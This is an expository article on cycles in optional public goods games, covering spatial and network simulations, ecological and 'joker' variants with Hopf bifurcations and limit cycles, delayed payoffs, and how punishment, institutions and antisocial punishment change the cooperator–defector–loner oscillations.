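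A cooperator at the border takes part in three games with three cooperators each, three with six and three with nine. It receives (9 + 18 + 27)r/9 = 6r and pays 9. A defector at the border takes part in three games with no cooperators, three with three and three with six, and earns (0 + 9 + 18)r/9 = 3r. The cooperator earns more when 6r − 9 > 3r, that is, when r > 3, and the border then moves into the defectors' territory.

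When copying is more random, such borders become ragged and cooperators need a higher r. At r = 3.8, cooperators would die out without loners. With loners, they survive in clusters surrounded by defectors, who are in turn surrounded by loners. Occasionally the cooperators break through and spread into the loners' territory.

At lower values of r, such as 2.2, the three strategies replace one another in waves that travel across the grid. An individual site goes through the same cycle as a well-mixed population, but different parts of the grid are at different stages. According to EvoLudo, a website with interactive simulations of these games, distance keeps the local cycles from synchronising. Their fluctuations mostly cancel out across a large grid, so no strategy comes close to disappearing everywhere at once.

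Chance can still eliminate a strategy on a small grid. Szabó and Hauert found that when r is slightly above 2, defectors survive as small islands among cooperators. If the last island disappears, cooperators take over the grid. The researchers therefore used grids with 400 to 2,000 sites along each side.

Where defectors cannot survive in the long run, they may still take a long time to die out. In one EvoLudo example with r = 3.7, loners vanish quickly, but the last defectors typically disappear only after 20,000 to 30,000 generations.

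### Random networks

On a grid, players have few neighbours, and these neighbours are close to one another. Random regular graphs separate these two features, because every player has the same number of neighbours but they can be anywhere in the population. EvoLudo gives results for such graphs with eight neighbours, groups of five and σ = 1, using the same updating procedure as in its grid simulations.

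| Enhancement factor r | Long-run outcome on a random regular graph |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Only loners |
| 2 to 2.2 | All three strategies, with oscillations |
| 2.2 to 3.6 | Usually only defectors |
| 3.6 to 4.6 | Cooperators and defectors |
| Above 4.6 | Only cooperators |

All three strategies coexist in a much narrower range of r than on the corresponding grid, where Hauert found that loners survive up to r = 3.01. The long-range connections synchronise the oscillations across the whole network. At r = 2.1, loners dominate most of the time, but short bursts of cooperation interrupt this dominance, each followed by an even shorter burst of defection.

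As r rises, the swings become wider. At r = 2.4, they grow until one strategy disappears, and another soon follows. Which strategy disappears first depends on chance, but it is usually the loners. Defectors then eliminate the cooperators, as they do in the compulsory game.

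## When does a public goods game have a true limit cycle?

The optional game has closed orbits of every size because the loner's payoff σ is the same however many people stay out. Participation grows when (r − 1)f, the average payoff of those who find a game, exceeds σ, and declines when (r − 1)f is below σ. Nothing in this rule narrows wide swings or widens narrow ones, and a stable limit cycle needs both effects.

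One way to get them is to let the value of staying out depend on how many do so. Replace σ with a function w(z), so that participation grows when (r − 1)f exceeds w(z). After division by a positive factor, as in the earlier proofs, a small area of population states expands at the rate

w′(z)/[f(1 − f)]

where w′ is the slope of w. If w rises with z, staying out becomes more attractive as more people do it, and the oscillations widen. If w falls with z, they shrink. If w is constant, they do neither, which is the case of the optional game. A function w that only rises or only falls rules out closed orbits altogether. A limit cycle therefore needs a w that rises in some places and falls in others, or some further force such as mutation.

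Changing whom players imitate does not by itself produce a limit cycle. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) divides the population of the optional game into two groups, and players compare their payoff with their own group's average. Depending on the starting state, the population spirals in to a rest point, follows a closed orbit, or approaches the heteroclinic cycle along the edges.

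### Empty space instead of loners

Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, analysed a public goods game that does have stable limit cycles. The players are all cooperators or defectors, but the population density can change. Let x and y now be the densities of cooperators and defectors, and z = 1 − x − y the share of empty space. Each game has room for N players, and each place is empty with probability z. Empty space therefore makes groups smaller, just as loners do, and the defectors' advantage over cooperators is the same function F(z) as in the optional game.

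Payoffs add to the birth rate:

x′ = x[z(Pc + b) − d]

y′ = y[z(Pd + b) − d]

Here b is the baseline birth rate for both types, and d is the death rate. The factor z appears because offspring need empty space.

Suppose b is smaller than d and almost everyone defects. The game then yields almost nothing, so deaths outnumber births, the population thins out and groups shrink. Once groups are small enough that contributing raises a player's own payoff, the share of cooperators rises. If enough cooperators are left, payoffs rise, births overtake deaths and the population recovers. Groups then grow again, and defectors regain their advantage.

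This feedback works only if the density can change. Hauert (2006), in the online tutorial *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, notes that if the death rate always adjusts to keep the density constant, the model reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. That leaves only one variable, which cannot oscillate on its own.

With f again as the cooperators' share of all players, x/(x + y), the two equations become

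f′ = −zf(1 − f)F(z)

z′ = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))[w(z) − (r − 1)f]

where

w(z) = (d/z − b)/(1 − z^(N−1))

The first equation differs from that of the optional game only by the factor z, which would not remove the constant of motion if σ in the second equation were constant. Replacing σ with the function w(z) does remove it. Individuals die at the rate d whether or not they find a game and whether or not there is room for their offspring, so the payoff that the population needs to maintain itself depends on its density.

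If b is smaller than d, w is very high both when space is almost full, because few offspring find a place, and when it is almost empty, because few players find a partner. Between these extremes, w has a single minimum. The ecological game therefore damps oscillations at high densities and amplifies them at low ones.

### From extinction to full cooperation

Hauert and colleagues track the rest point Q, where cooperators and defectors coexist at constant densities, as the enhancement factor rises. Their main example has N = 8, b = 1 and d = 1.2.

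| Enhancement factor r | Rest point Q | Outcome from a favourable start |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.077 | None | Extinction |
| 2.077 to 2.166 | Repels, without rotation | Extinction |
| 2.166 to 2.366 | Repels, with rotation | Extinction, after growing oscillations near Q |
| 2.366 to 3.52 | Attracts, with rotation | Steady coexistence, after shrinking oscillations |
| 3.52 to 6.530 | Attracts, without rotation | Steady coexistence |
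| Above 6.530 | None | Full cooperation |

Oscillations occur in the lower part of this range. As r increases, they first become damped, then disappear, and finally the defectors disappear too.

Cooperators also become steadily more common as r rises, unlike in the optional game. At r = 3, cooperators fill 12 percent of the space at Q and defectors fill 19 percent. The figures are 34 and 28 percent at r = 5, and 57 and 18 percent at r = 6. In the optional game, a more productive pool mainly attracts free riders, because the payoff people require for taking part is fixed. Here, a denser population needs a higher payoff to maintain itself, and only a larger share of cooperators can produce it.

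Full cooperation begins at r = 6.530, well below the group size of 8. At that point, even a population of only cooperators leaves about 18 percent of the space empty, so a player's group has 6.7 members on average, and defectors cannot invade.

At every r in this example, some starting conditions lead to extinction. If the density is too low, players seldom find partners, and even a population of pure cooperators dies out. Ecologists call such a positive link between density and growth an Allee effect, and usually attribute it to the difficulty of finding mates.

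If the baseline birth rate b exceeds the death rate d, defectors can survive on their own at a density of 1 − d/b, and the population never dies out. With N = 8, b = 1 and d = 0.8, only defectors survive below r = 2.546, both types coexist up to 7.098, and only cooperators survive above that. Hauert and colleagues prove that Q is always stable when b > d. There are also no limit cycles, because w(z) decreases for every z, so areas shrink everywhere.

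### Where the rest point changes stability

When b is less than d, Q changes from repelling to attracting at a single value of r, which Hauert and colleagues call r_Hopf. If b = 0, one can calculate r_Hopf exactly.

Small deviations from Q neither grow nor shrink when w has zero slope there. For b = 0, w(z) is d/[z(1 − z^(N−1))], so its slope is zero where the product z(1 − z^(N−1)) is largest. This product is the chance that an offspring finds room, multiplied by the chance that a player finds a partner. Its slope is 1 − Nz^(N−1), which is zero when

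z^(N−1) = 1/N

For N = 8, this gives 74.3 percent empty space. With less empty space than this, a fall in density mainly makes room for offspring, so births per head rise and the density recovers. With more, a fall in density mainly makes partners scarce, so births per head fall and the density drops further.

The share of empty space at Q must also satisfy F(z) = 0. Since z^(N−1) is 1/N and z^N is z/N, this condition becomes

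1 + (r − 1)/N − (r/N)(1 − z/N)/(1 − z) = 0

Multiplying by N and collecting the terms with r gives

N − 1 = r(N − 1)z/[N(1 − z)]

so r = N(1/z − 1). Since 1/z is N^(1/(N−1)), the result is

r_Hopf = N(N^(1/(N−1)) − 1)

This is about 2.48 for N = 5, 2.77 for N = 8 and 3.04 for N = 12. It does not depend on the death rate d, although d must be low enough for Q to exist.

As r rises, contributing becomes worthwhile in larger groups, so the share of empty space at Q falls. Oscillations occur below r_Hopf because the population at Q is so sparse that a shortage of partners amplifies every disturbance, whereas above r_Hopf crowding corrects disturbances.

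### Stable and unstable cycles

In the linear approximation at r_Hopf, deviations from Q rotate without growing or shrinking, as they do in the optional game. But this game has no constant of motion, so their actual behavior depends on the nonlinear terms the approximation omits.

Mathematicians summarise these terms in a number called the first Lyapunov coefficient. Let A be the size of an oscillation. Close to the Hopf point, A changes approximately at the rate

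A′ = αA + βA³

Here α is the growth rate of very small oscillations, which is positive below r_Hopf and negative above it. β has the same sign as the first Lyapunov coefficient. The oscillation size A stays constant when αA and βA³ cancel, at A = √(−α/β). This solution exists only if α and β have opposite signs.

If β is negative, the population has a stable limit cycle when α is positive, just below r_Hopf. Small oscillations grow and larger ones shrink, and both approach the same size. This kind of Hopf bifurcation is called supercritical.

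If β is positive, the bifurcation is subcritical, and an unstable cycle exists just above r_Hopf. Oscillations inside the cycle die out and those outside it grow, so no population settles on it. The cycle marks how large a disturbance can be before the population no longer returns to steady coexistence.

For b = 0, Hauert and colleagues find that the sign depends only on the group size, through the expression

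N − 2(1 + a) + Na(2a − 3), where a = N^(1/(N−1))

Its value is −0.060 for N = 5, −0.010 for N = 8 and +0.011 for N = 9. It crosses zero at N = 8.493, so the bifurcation produces stable cycles in groups of up to eight and unstable ones in groups of nine or more.

Larger groups can have stable cycles too. Close to N = 8.493, β is almost zero, so the next term in the approximation, proportional to A⁵, matters. Hauert and colleagues calculate numerically that this term is negative, so it shrinks large oscillations even if βA³ amplifies medium ones. Just above r_Hopf, an unstable cycle then surrounds Q, and a larger, stable cycle surrounds both. As r rises further, the two cycles merge and disappear, leaving only the stable rest point. This is called a Bautin bifurcation. Hauert and colleagues claim "strong evidence" for it but no proof.

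The first description of the ecological game, published in 2006, did not include limit cycles. Later that year, in a correction to *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) called their original analysis incomplete and reported the cycles. For N = 8 and d = 0.5, they showed a stable limit cycle at r = 2.76, just below the Hopf point at 2.7672. For N = 12, where the Hopf point is at 3.0414, they found the pair of cycles at r = 3.05. At this value, a population that starts near Q settles into steady coexistence, and one that starts between the inner and outer cycles ends up oscillating. Under sufficiently unfavorable initial conditions, the population dies out.

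### How much the ecological cycles matter

The correction describes the range of r with limit cycles as "very small". As r falls below r_Hopf, the cycle quickly widens until it disappears, and the population then goes extinct. Hauert remarks in the tutorial that the cycles may have limited relevance for biology because they occur in such narrow intervals of r.

A second difficulty is that setting b = 0 allows negative birth rates. A lone cooperator in a full group of defectors earns r/N − 1, which is negative when r is below N, so the birth rate z(Pc + b) would be negative too. Counting negative births as extra deaths would make an individual more likely to die when there was more empty space, because the birth rate is multiplied by z.

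Birth rates cannot be negative, so b must be at least 1 − r/N. Hauert and colleagues repeated the analysis numerically with b at this minimum. Stable cycles then occurred in a much smaller range of conditions, and the Hopf bifurcation was always subcritical for groups of seven or more. With b = 1, which prevents negative birth rates for every r and N, they found only unstable cycles. The example in the table above has b = 1, so its Hopf point at 2.366 does not produce a stable limit cycle. Sustained oscillation in this model is therefore most likely with a small group, a low baseline birth rate and an r just below the Hopf point.

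As in the optional game, groups of two cannot produce oscillations. Hauert notes that the population then either dies out or loses its defectors. Other two-player models do have limit cycles, including the ecological versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Zhang and Hui (2011) studied in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. In those models, cooperation can evolve only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

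Movement between populations can destabilize Q even where it is stable in an isolated population. In *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks*, Roy, Anwar and colleagues (2026) placed the ecological game on a network of 1,000 connected populations, with N = 30, b = 1, d = 1.3 and r = 4. This r is above the Hopf point, which is close to r = 3 for these values of N, b and d, so an isolated population settles at Q, with a density of 2.0 percent for cooperators and 10.2 percent for defectors.

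Roy and colleagues then let defectors move between populations 100 times as fast as cooperators. Small differences between the populations grew, and about 35 percent of the populations ended up with more cooperators than defectors. The average density of cooperators rose to 10.2 percent and that of defectors to 16.7 percent. However, the densities formed a fixed pattern across the network rather than oscillating.

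### Destructive agents

A different public goods game has limit cycles over a much wider range of r. Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, replace loners with "jokers", who gain nothing from the game and damage it for everyone else. Each joker inflicts a total damage D, which the participants share equally. In a group with S participants, k cooperators and N − S jokers, the payoffs are

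defector: [rk − D(N − S)]/S

cooperator: the same, minus 1

joker: 0

Jokers spread among defectors, who earn less than zero once there is damage to share. A lone cooperator among jokers keeps the whole return on their own contribution and bears all the damage, for a payoff of r − 1 − (N − 1)D. If this is positive, cooperators spread among jokers. If r is also below N, defectors spread among cooperators. The condition for all three takeovers is

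1 + (N − 1)D < r < N

With N = 5 and D = 0.4, r must lie between 2.6 and 5. If r is below this range, only jokers survive.

Here w(z) is the average damage per participant. It always rises with the share of jokers, because more jokers do more damage and leave fewer participants to share it. Oscillations around the rest point therefore widen, and the population approaches the heteroclinic cycle along the edges of the triangle. Each oscillation takes longer than the one before, so this is not a limit cycle.

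Mutation pushes the population inward from the edges, as it does in rock-paper-scissors when losses exceed gains. If the mutation rate is low, the rest point still repels nearby states. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that an orbit in a bounded part of a plane must approach a closed orbit if it cannot approach a rest point. The population therefore ends up on a limit cycle.

With N = 5, r = 3 and D = 0.4, Arenas and colleagues found a stable limit cycle at a mutation rate of 0.005. The cycle grows if jokers do more damage or mutation becomes rarer. It disappears in a Hopf bifurcation when the mutation rate rises above a threshold, typically about 0.01, and the population then settles into a steady mixture. Kouvaris, Requejo and colleagues confirmed that the bifurcation is supercritical for N = 5 and r = 3 in *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive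 agents* (2018). They also connected 1,000 such populations in a ring. Under some conditions all the populations oscillated in step, and under others only some clusters did.

If the damage D is zero, jokers only make groups smaller. The cycle then vanishes and cooperators die out, so in this model the damage keeps cooperation going, in short bursts. At the rest point for D = 0.4 without mutation, cooperators make up only about 8 percent of the population.

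Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012) tested whether the cycles persist under random fluctuations in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*. They simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 under three copying rules, with a mutation rate of 0.001. The three strategies replaced one another in the same order every time, but in the populations of 100 the swings were irregular under some of the copying rules.

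When mutations are extremely rare and players copy only those who did better, such a population spends a third of its time in each of the three pure states. It leaves the all-joker state sooner than a population in the optional game leaves the all-loner state, because a single cooperator already earns a positive payoff among jokers.

### A shared environment

A second variable can also come from the environment. Contributors may enrich a resource or improve the conditions of the game, which in turn affects whether contributing is advantageous.

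Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, studied such feedback in a public goods game and used r as a parameter. Everyone must take part, but each group plays one of two versions of the game. With synergy, each further contribution is worth 1 + s times as much as the one before. With discounting, it is worth 1 − s times as much. The probability of discounting, p, rises when cooperators are common and falls when they are rare:

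p′ = εp(1 − p)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here x is the share of cooperators, ε is how fast the environment changes, and θ is how strongly cooperators affect the environment relative to defectors. The equation for x is the replicator equation.

With θ = 2, the environment stops changing when a third of the population cooperates. For N = 5 and s = 0.8, Jiang and colleagues' formulas give the following outcomes.

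| Enhancement factor r | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Full defection |
| 5 to 7.6 | Stable limit cycle |
| 7.6 to 17.3 | Steady coexistence, with a third cooperating |
| Above 17.3 | Steady coexistence with more cooperators, and eventually full cooperation |

Defection wins below r = N because a lone contribution returns only r/N in both versions of the game, so a few cooperators among defectors always lose. The oscillations therefore begin at r = N, where those of the optional game end.

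Above that threshold, a higher enhancement factor r replaces oscillation with steady coexistence, as in the ecological game. At the rest point, contributing must exactly break even, which takes more discounting when r is higher. An increase in cooperators makes contributing more profitable under synergy, so small changes grow, but less profitable under discounting, so they shrink. A large enough r therefore makes small changes shrink overall instead of growing. Jiang and colleagues also find that a higher θ narrows the range of conditions with limit cycles, and that a faster environment makes p swing more widely without greatly affecting the swings in cooperation.

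Most work on environmental feedback concerns games between two players. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) models a resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. Cooperation has the higher payoff when the resource is scarce, and defection does when it is plentiful. Without mutation, the population can have neutral closed orbits or approach a heteroclinic cycle. Gong and colleagues proved that mutation can produce stable limit cycles, which attract almost every starting state. When the orbits are neutral without mutation, however, any amount of mutation eliminates all closed orbits. Mutation has the same two effects in the games with jokers and with loners.

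Random variation in the resource can have a similar effect. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, let the amount available to players fluctuate around its average in a two-player game of this type. Noise made the population settle at the rest point in cases where the orbits were otherwise neutral. In one case with a heteroclinic cycle, the population had a stable limit cycle when the noise was just below a critical level of about 0.75, and settled at the rest point above that level. In their simulations of finite populations, stronger noise always reduced the swings, but limit cycles and heteroclinic cycles were indistinguishable.

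### Delayed payoffs

Players who respond to old information can also make a population overshoot a stable mixture. If the delay is long enough, the overshooting no longer dies out.

In *Replicator dynamics of an N-player snowdrift game with delayed payoffs*, Wettergren (2021) found a critical delay of this kind. In a snowdrift game, contributors share the work of a task that benefits everybody, so a player does better by contributing when too few others do. The game is related to the public goods game but has a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Beyond the critical delay, the population oscillates around this mixture instead of approaching it.

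The other evidence concerns two-player games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation* (Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2020) combines delay with mutation and derives conditions for stable limit cycles. With two strategies, mutation alone cannot produce these cycles, and in some games delay alone cannot either. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) reports sustained cycles when players' past cooperation determines which game they play now, but only if the delay destabilises a rest point where both strategies are present.

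The ordinary compulsory game has no such rest point. A cooperator's disadvantage, c(1 − r/N), is the same for every mixture of strategies, so old payoffs show the same difference as current ones. If players judge both strategies by equally old information, the delay has no effect on the replicator equation.

In the optional game, delay does have an effect. If all players respond to payoffs from a short time τ ago, the equations for small oscillations become

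a′(t) = Ab(t − τ)

b′(t) = −Ba(t − τ)

where a and b are again the deviations of f and z from their values at Q. The oscillations then grow at a rate of about ω²τ, where ω is their angular frequency without delay. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, ω² is 0.117 and one oscillation takes 18.4 time units, so a delay of only 0.1 makes each swing about 24 percent wider than the last. Mutation shrinks small oscillations and could offset this growth. Whether the two together produce a stable limit cycle depends on how they affect large oscillations, which this approximation leaves out.

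## What happens to the oscillations when players can punish?

Experiments show that many people will pay to punish free riders, and that such punishment can keep contributions high. Modeling it requires at least one more strategy. Adding a punishing strategy to the compulsory game does not produce oscillations, although the third strategy in the optional game made them possible.

### Punishment in the compulsory game

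In *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, Hauert and colleagues add a second stage to the compulsory game. After the pool is shared, each player can fine every co-player who defected. A fine costs the defector β and the punisher γ. Players choose whether to contribute and whether to punish, which gives four strategies. All four get the same average return from their co-players' contributions. The table lists what each strategy loses by contributing, fining and being fined, when a contribution costs 1.

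| Strategy | Share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator: contributes, does not punish | x | 1 − r/N |
| Punisher: contributes and punishes | v | 1 − r/N + γ(N − 1)(y + q) |
| Defector: does neither | y | β(N − 1)(v + q) |
| Punishing defector: only punishes | q | β(N − 1)(v + q) + γ(N − 1)(y + q) |

Punishers earn less than cooperators whenever anyone defects, because they pay to impose fines. The ratio of punishers to cooperators, v/x, therefore falls as long as there are defectors of either kind. In a cycle this ratio would have to return to its earlier value, so a population with all four strategies cannot cycle.

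Punishing others lowers a defector's own payoff by as much as it lowers a contributor's, so q/y and v/x fall at the same rate, and the quotient vy/(xq) is a constant of motion. The four shares sum to 1, so only three can vary freely, and this constant confines the population to a surface. In the optional game, where two shares are free, the Hamiltonian H confines the population to a closed curve.

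Without defectors, nobody pays or imposes fines, so every mixture of cooperators and punishers is a rest point. A rare defector would save 1 − r/N by not contributing and would pay β to each punisher among N − 1 co-players. Defectors therefore cannot invade if

v > (1 − r/N)/(β(N − 1))

Hauert and colleagues use an example with r = 1.5 and a fine of half the contribution. In groups of five, punishers must make up at least 35 percent of the population to keep defectors out. In groups of ten, 19 percent is enough, because a defector meets more punishers in a larger group.

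From any mixture of the four strategies, the population ends up either with enough punishers to deter defectors or with defectors only. But cooperators and punishers earn the same when nobody defects, so random shocks can gradually reduce the share of punishers. Once too few remain to deter defection, defectors can invade. Hauert and colleagues conclude that defection wins in the long run.

Reputation can prevent this. Suppose that contributors learn their co-players' types with a small probability μ, and withhold their contribution if none of the others would punish them. Cooperators then lose some contributions that punishers would have received. In a population without defectors, punishers therefore earn more than cooperators and replace them. The all-punisher and all-defector states are both asymptotically stable, and the starting mixture determines which one the population reaches.

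In the example with groups of five and μ = 0.2, the boundary between the two outcomes contains a rest point where about 34 percent of players are willing to punish and 7 percent defect. This point is a saddle, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. A closed orbit on a surface of this kind cannot have a saddle as the only rest point inside it, so reputation does not produce cycles either.

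Sigmund points out that the model still doesn't explain how punishment begins. A lone punisher among defectors must fine everyone they meet, which lowers their own payoff so much that nobody would copy them.

### Two outcomes in the optional game

The optional game can avoid this difficulty, because punishers can appear when most people are loners and there is hardly anyone to fine. In Sigmund's version, punishers always take part, contribute and fine each defector in their group. Loners neither pay nor impose fines, and defectors never punish.

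Punishers earn γ(N − 1)y less than cooperators, so the ratio of punishers to cooperators, v/x, falls whenever there are defectors, as in the compulsory game. The four strategies therefore cannot cycle together. In *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006) found that the population may either end up as a mixture of cooperators and punishers or lose its punishers and oscillate.

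This example again uses N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, with a fine of β = 1 that costs the punisher γ = 0.3. If everyone takes part, a rare defector saves 0.4 by not contributing and expects to pay 4v in fines, where v is the fraction of punishers. Defectors therefore cannot invade a population of cooperators and punishers if more than 10 percent are punishers. Loners cannot invade either, because they earn 1 and contributors earn 2.

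In the others-only game, where contributors get nothing back from their own contributions, the same fine requires more than 25 percent punishers. A population that doesn't reach the cooperative outcome ends up consisting of loners instead of cycling in closed orbits, as also happens in the self-returning game when r is 2 or less.

### Why the closed orbits repel punishers

Suppose that the population is on one of the closed orbits and a few punishers appear. There are too few of them to affect anyone else's payoff noticeably. Since they earn the same as cooperators apart from the cost of the fines, their share grows at the rate

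Pv − P̄ = (Px − P̄) − γ(N − 1)y

Px − P̄ averages zero over a closed orbit, so the average growth rate of punishers is

−γ(N − 1)ȳ

where ȳ is the average share of defectors on the orbit. This is negative, so punishers become rarer with each cycle.

Punishers do increase for part of the cycle. On the orbit where loners vary between 6.2 and 90 percent, the population at one point is 45 percent cooperators, 9 percent defectors and 46 percent loners. Cooperators are then growing at 29 percent per unit of time and punishers at 18 percent. Later, when cooperators are at 9 percent and defectors at 45 percent, cooperators are shrinking at 29 percent and punishers at 83 percent. Cooperators regain what they lose over a full cycle, but punishers do not, because they also give up some of their payoff to fine defectors. Defectors average about 21 percent of the population and the cycle lasts about 32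 units of time, so punishers fall to less than a thousandth of their earlier share in a single cycle.

A closed orbit therefore attracts nearby populations that contain a few punishers. It is not a limit cycle, because the neighbouring orbits without punishers are also closed.

### Why Sigmund turns to finite populations

Sigmund writes that the replicator equation has "little predictive value" for this game, because the slightest change to the model can lead to a different outcome. The cooperative outcome is a line of rest points, and the oscillating one is a family of closed orbits. Nothing holds the population at a particular point or on a particular orbit.

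For example, a population with 30 percent punishers and 70 percent cooperators is safe from defectors. But if chance replaces punishers with cooperators until only 5 percent punish, a few defectors are enough to start the oscillations. Mutation can also reintroduce punishers while the population oscillates. Calculating how often the population would move from one outcome to the other requires a model that includes chance and mutation, which the replicator equation alone does not.

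James Fowler had already proposed in 2005 that the option to stay out helps punishment become established. In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues credit him with the idea but object to his assumptions that a single contributor can play the public goods game alone and that punishers fine cooperators for failing to punish even when there are no defectors. Correcting these assumptions leads to the inconclusive model above, so Hauert and colleagues studied finite populations instead.

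### From freedom to coercion

In their model, players tend to copy those with higher payoffs and very rarely switch strategy at random, so the whole population almost always uses a single strategy. The table gives the share of time the population spends using each strategy for M = 100, N = 5, r = 3, σ = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.3.

| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
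| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | 100% | none |
| Optional, without punishers | none | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, with punishers who also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

In the compulsory game, neither a single cooperator nor a single punisher can replace the defectors. In the optional game, a single loner among defectors has a 25 percent chance of taking over the population. A single punisher then has a 7 percent chance of replacing the loners, the same as a single cooperator, because neither meets any defectors. Once everyone punishes, defectors cannot invade, and a single cooperator has a 1 percent chance of taking over.

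Punishment arises through the familiar cycle. Defectors replace cooperators and loners replace defectors, but then punishers, rather than cooperators, may replace the loners. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* notes that loners make up only a small share of the long-run distribution but are essential to cooperation.

Sigmund's simpler model shows how long the oscillations last. In this model, random switches between strategies are rare, and whoever earned less always copies the other player. With punishers included, each random switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other three strategies.

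An all-punisher population then lasts 3M random switches on average, or about 300 when M = 100. One switch in three produces a cooperator, who earns the same as the punishers and has only a 1/M chance of taking over by luck. Once a cooperator does take over, the population passes through the cooperator, defector and loner states, each lasting about three switches. Punishers and cooperators are equally likely to replace the loners, so the population goes through this cycle twice on average, taking about 18 switches, before punishers return.

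The population therefore spends about 300 out of every 318 switches, or 94 percent of its time, in the all-punisher state. Sigmund's exact result is that it spends 2/(M + 8) of its time, or just under 2 percent, in each of the other three states. In a population of 1,000, punishers prevail more than 99 percent of the time, because cooperators take even longer to replace them by chance.

When players can punish, the oscillations still occur, but only briefly, between long periods when punishers dominate. Hauert and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with a mutation rate of 0.001. The population oscillated at first, and then punishers took over. Occasionally cooperators replaced the punishers, and the oscillations resumed until punishers returned.

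This comparison between the optional and compulsory games holds best when mutation is rare. When mutation is frequent, punishers can also prevail in the compulsory game. New defectors keep appearing and punishers keep fining them, so there is no period without defectors in which cooperators could undermine punishment and then lose to the next defectors.

### Punishing more people

Hauert and colleagues found that cooperation changes little if punishers also fine cooperators who leave the punishing to others. A cooperator's failure to punish shows only when there is a defector in the group, and with rare mutation, cooperators, defectors and punishers are seldom present together.

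Fining loners as well as defectors makes punishment less common. It makes an all-punisher population more secure, but it also makes it harder for punishers to replace loners. A lone punisher among loners now has to fine everyone else in the sample, and its chance of taking over falls from 7 to 0.5 percent. When fines for loners are as high as fines for defectors, the population spends 40 percent of its time punishing instead of 72 percent, as the table shows.

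### Penalties imposed by an institution

A fixed institution can also impose the fines, so that penalties exist from the start and there is no separate group of punishers for cooperators to undercut. Sasaki (2013) studied this case in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*. Everyone who takes part pays a fee σ, while loners pay nothing. Contributors get no return from their own contributions, so without penalties the model has no closed orbits.

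If everyone takes part and a share x cooperates, a cooperator's advantage over a defector is

Pc − Pd = −c + δ(1 + x + x² + … + x^(N−1))

where δ sets the size of the penalty. The formula corresponds to a fixed total penalty of Nδ per group, which the defectors share. A single defector pays all of it, so penalties work best when defectors are rare.

When almost everyone defects, the sum in brackets is close to 1, so in the compulsory game a few cooperators can spread only if δ exceeds c. When almost everyone cooperates, the sum is close to N, so a δ above c/N is enough to keep defectors out. If δ is between c/N and c, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. With N = 5 and δ = c/2, cooperation takes over only if that share is above about 52 percent.

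If players can stay out, the population no longer gets stuck in defection. Loners replace the defectors, and cooperators replace the loners as long as σ is less than (r − 1)c. A high enough penalty then keeps defectors from returning and completing the cycle. Sasaki found that penalties that give the compulsory game two possible outcomes lead to cooperation in the optional game. In groups of five, escaping defection therefore takes a δ just over c/5, compared with c in the compulsory game.

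Rewards have the opposite pattern. If cooperators share a fixed total reward, each gets more when there are fewer of them. In the compulsory game, a δ between c/N and c therefore leads to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Punishers may also pay into a common fund in advance. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* models this with N = 5 and an enhancement factor of 3, and its punishers also penalise players who do not pay into the fund. When participation is optional, the population again either ends up with only punishers or follows periodic orbits without them.

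The outcome changes if players who offer rewards replace loners. Cooperators, defectors and rewarders also follow closed orbits, but rare punishers can now invade because the rewards they receive make up for what they lose by punishing. In the models without rewards, that loss causes punishers to die out on the closed orbits. With rewards, cooperators typically disappear first, and the remaining three strategies then replace one another in widening swings until only punishers are left.

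### When opting out does not help

In 2009, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd argued that optional participation favours cooperation only under particular assumptions about payoffs. Two steps on the route to punishment depend on these assumptions. First, loners must do better than defectors, or defection persists. This is plausible if a person can gather food alone instead of joining an unsuccessful hunt, but not if living alone is worse than living among free riders. Second, a few contributors must do better than loners. If a joint project produces nothing until many people contribute, a small group of contributors will earn less than loners.

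Hauert and colleagues give examples of people opting out of a public good, such as collecting mushrooms instead of joining a hunt, or growing potatoes on their own land instead of giving it over to a commons that is likely to be overgrazed. They acknowledge that nobody can opt out of efforts to preserve the climate, where their model predicts widespread defection.

Another objection is that the models of freedom and coercion allow only contributors to punish, while in experiments some defectors punish cooperators. David Rand and Martin Nowak found in 2011 that when mutation is rare, selection no longer favours cooperation in the optional game if such antisocial punishment is possible.

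Punishment by loners is enough to block the route to cooperation. With the payoffs used above, suppose two contributors meet in a sample of five and the three loners fine each of them. Each contributor earns 2 from the game but loses 3 in fines, ending with −1. Each loner pays 0.6 for the two fines and keeps 0.4, so the loners do better. When nobody takes part, being ready to punish costs loners nothing, so it can spread among them by chance.

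Julián García and Arne Traulsen replied in 2012 that cooperation can evolve even if defectors can punish cooperators, as long as loners cannot punish. A defector who punishes contributors still earns less than a loner when everyone defects, so the population can leave the all-defector state. Cooperators or punishers can then replace the loners, who cannot punish them. The disagreement is largely about whether people who stay out of a joint effort can still punish those who take part. García and Traulsen's assumption is more natural if people who stay home from a hunt have no contact with the hunters, and less convincing if they all live in the same village.

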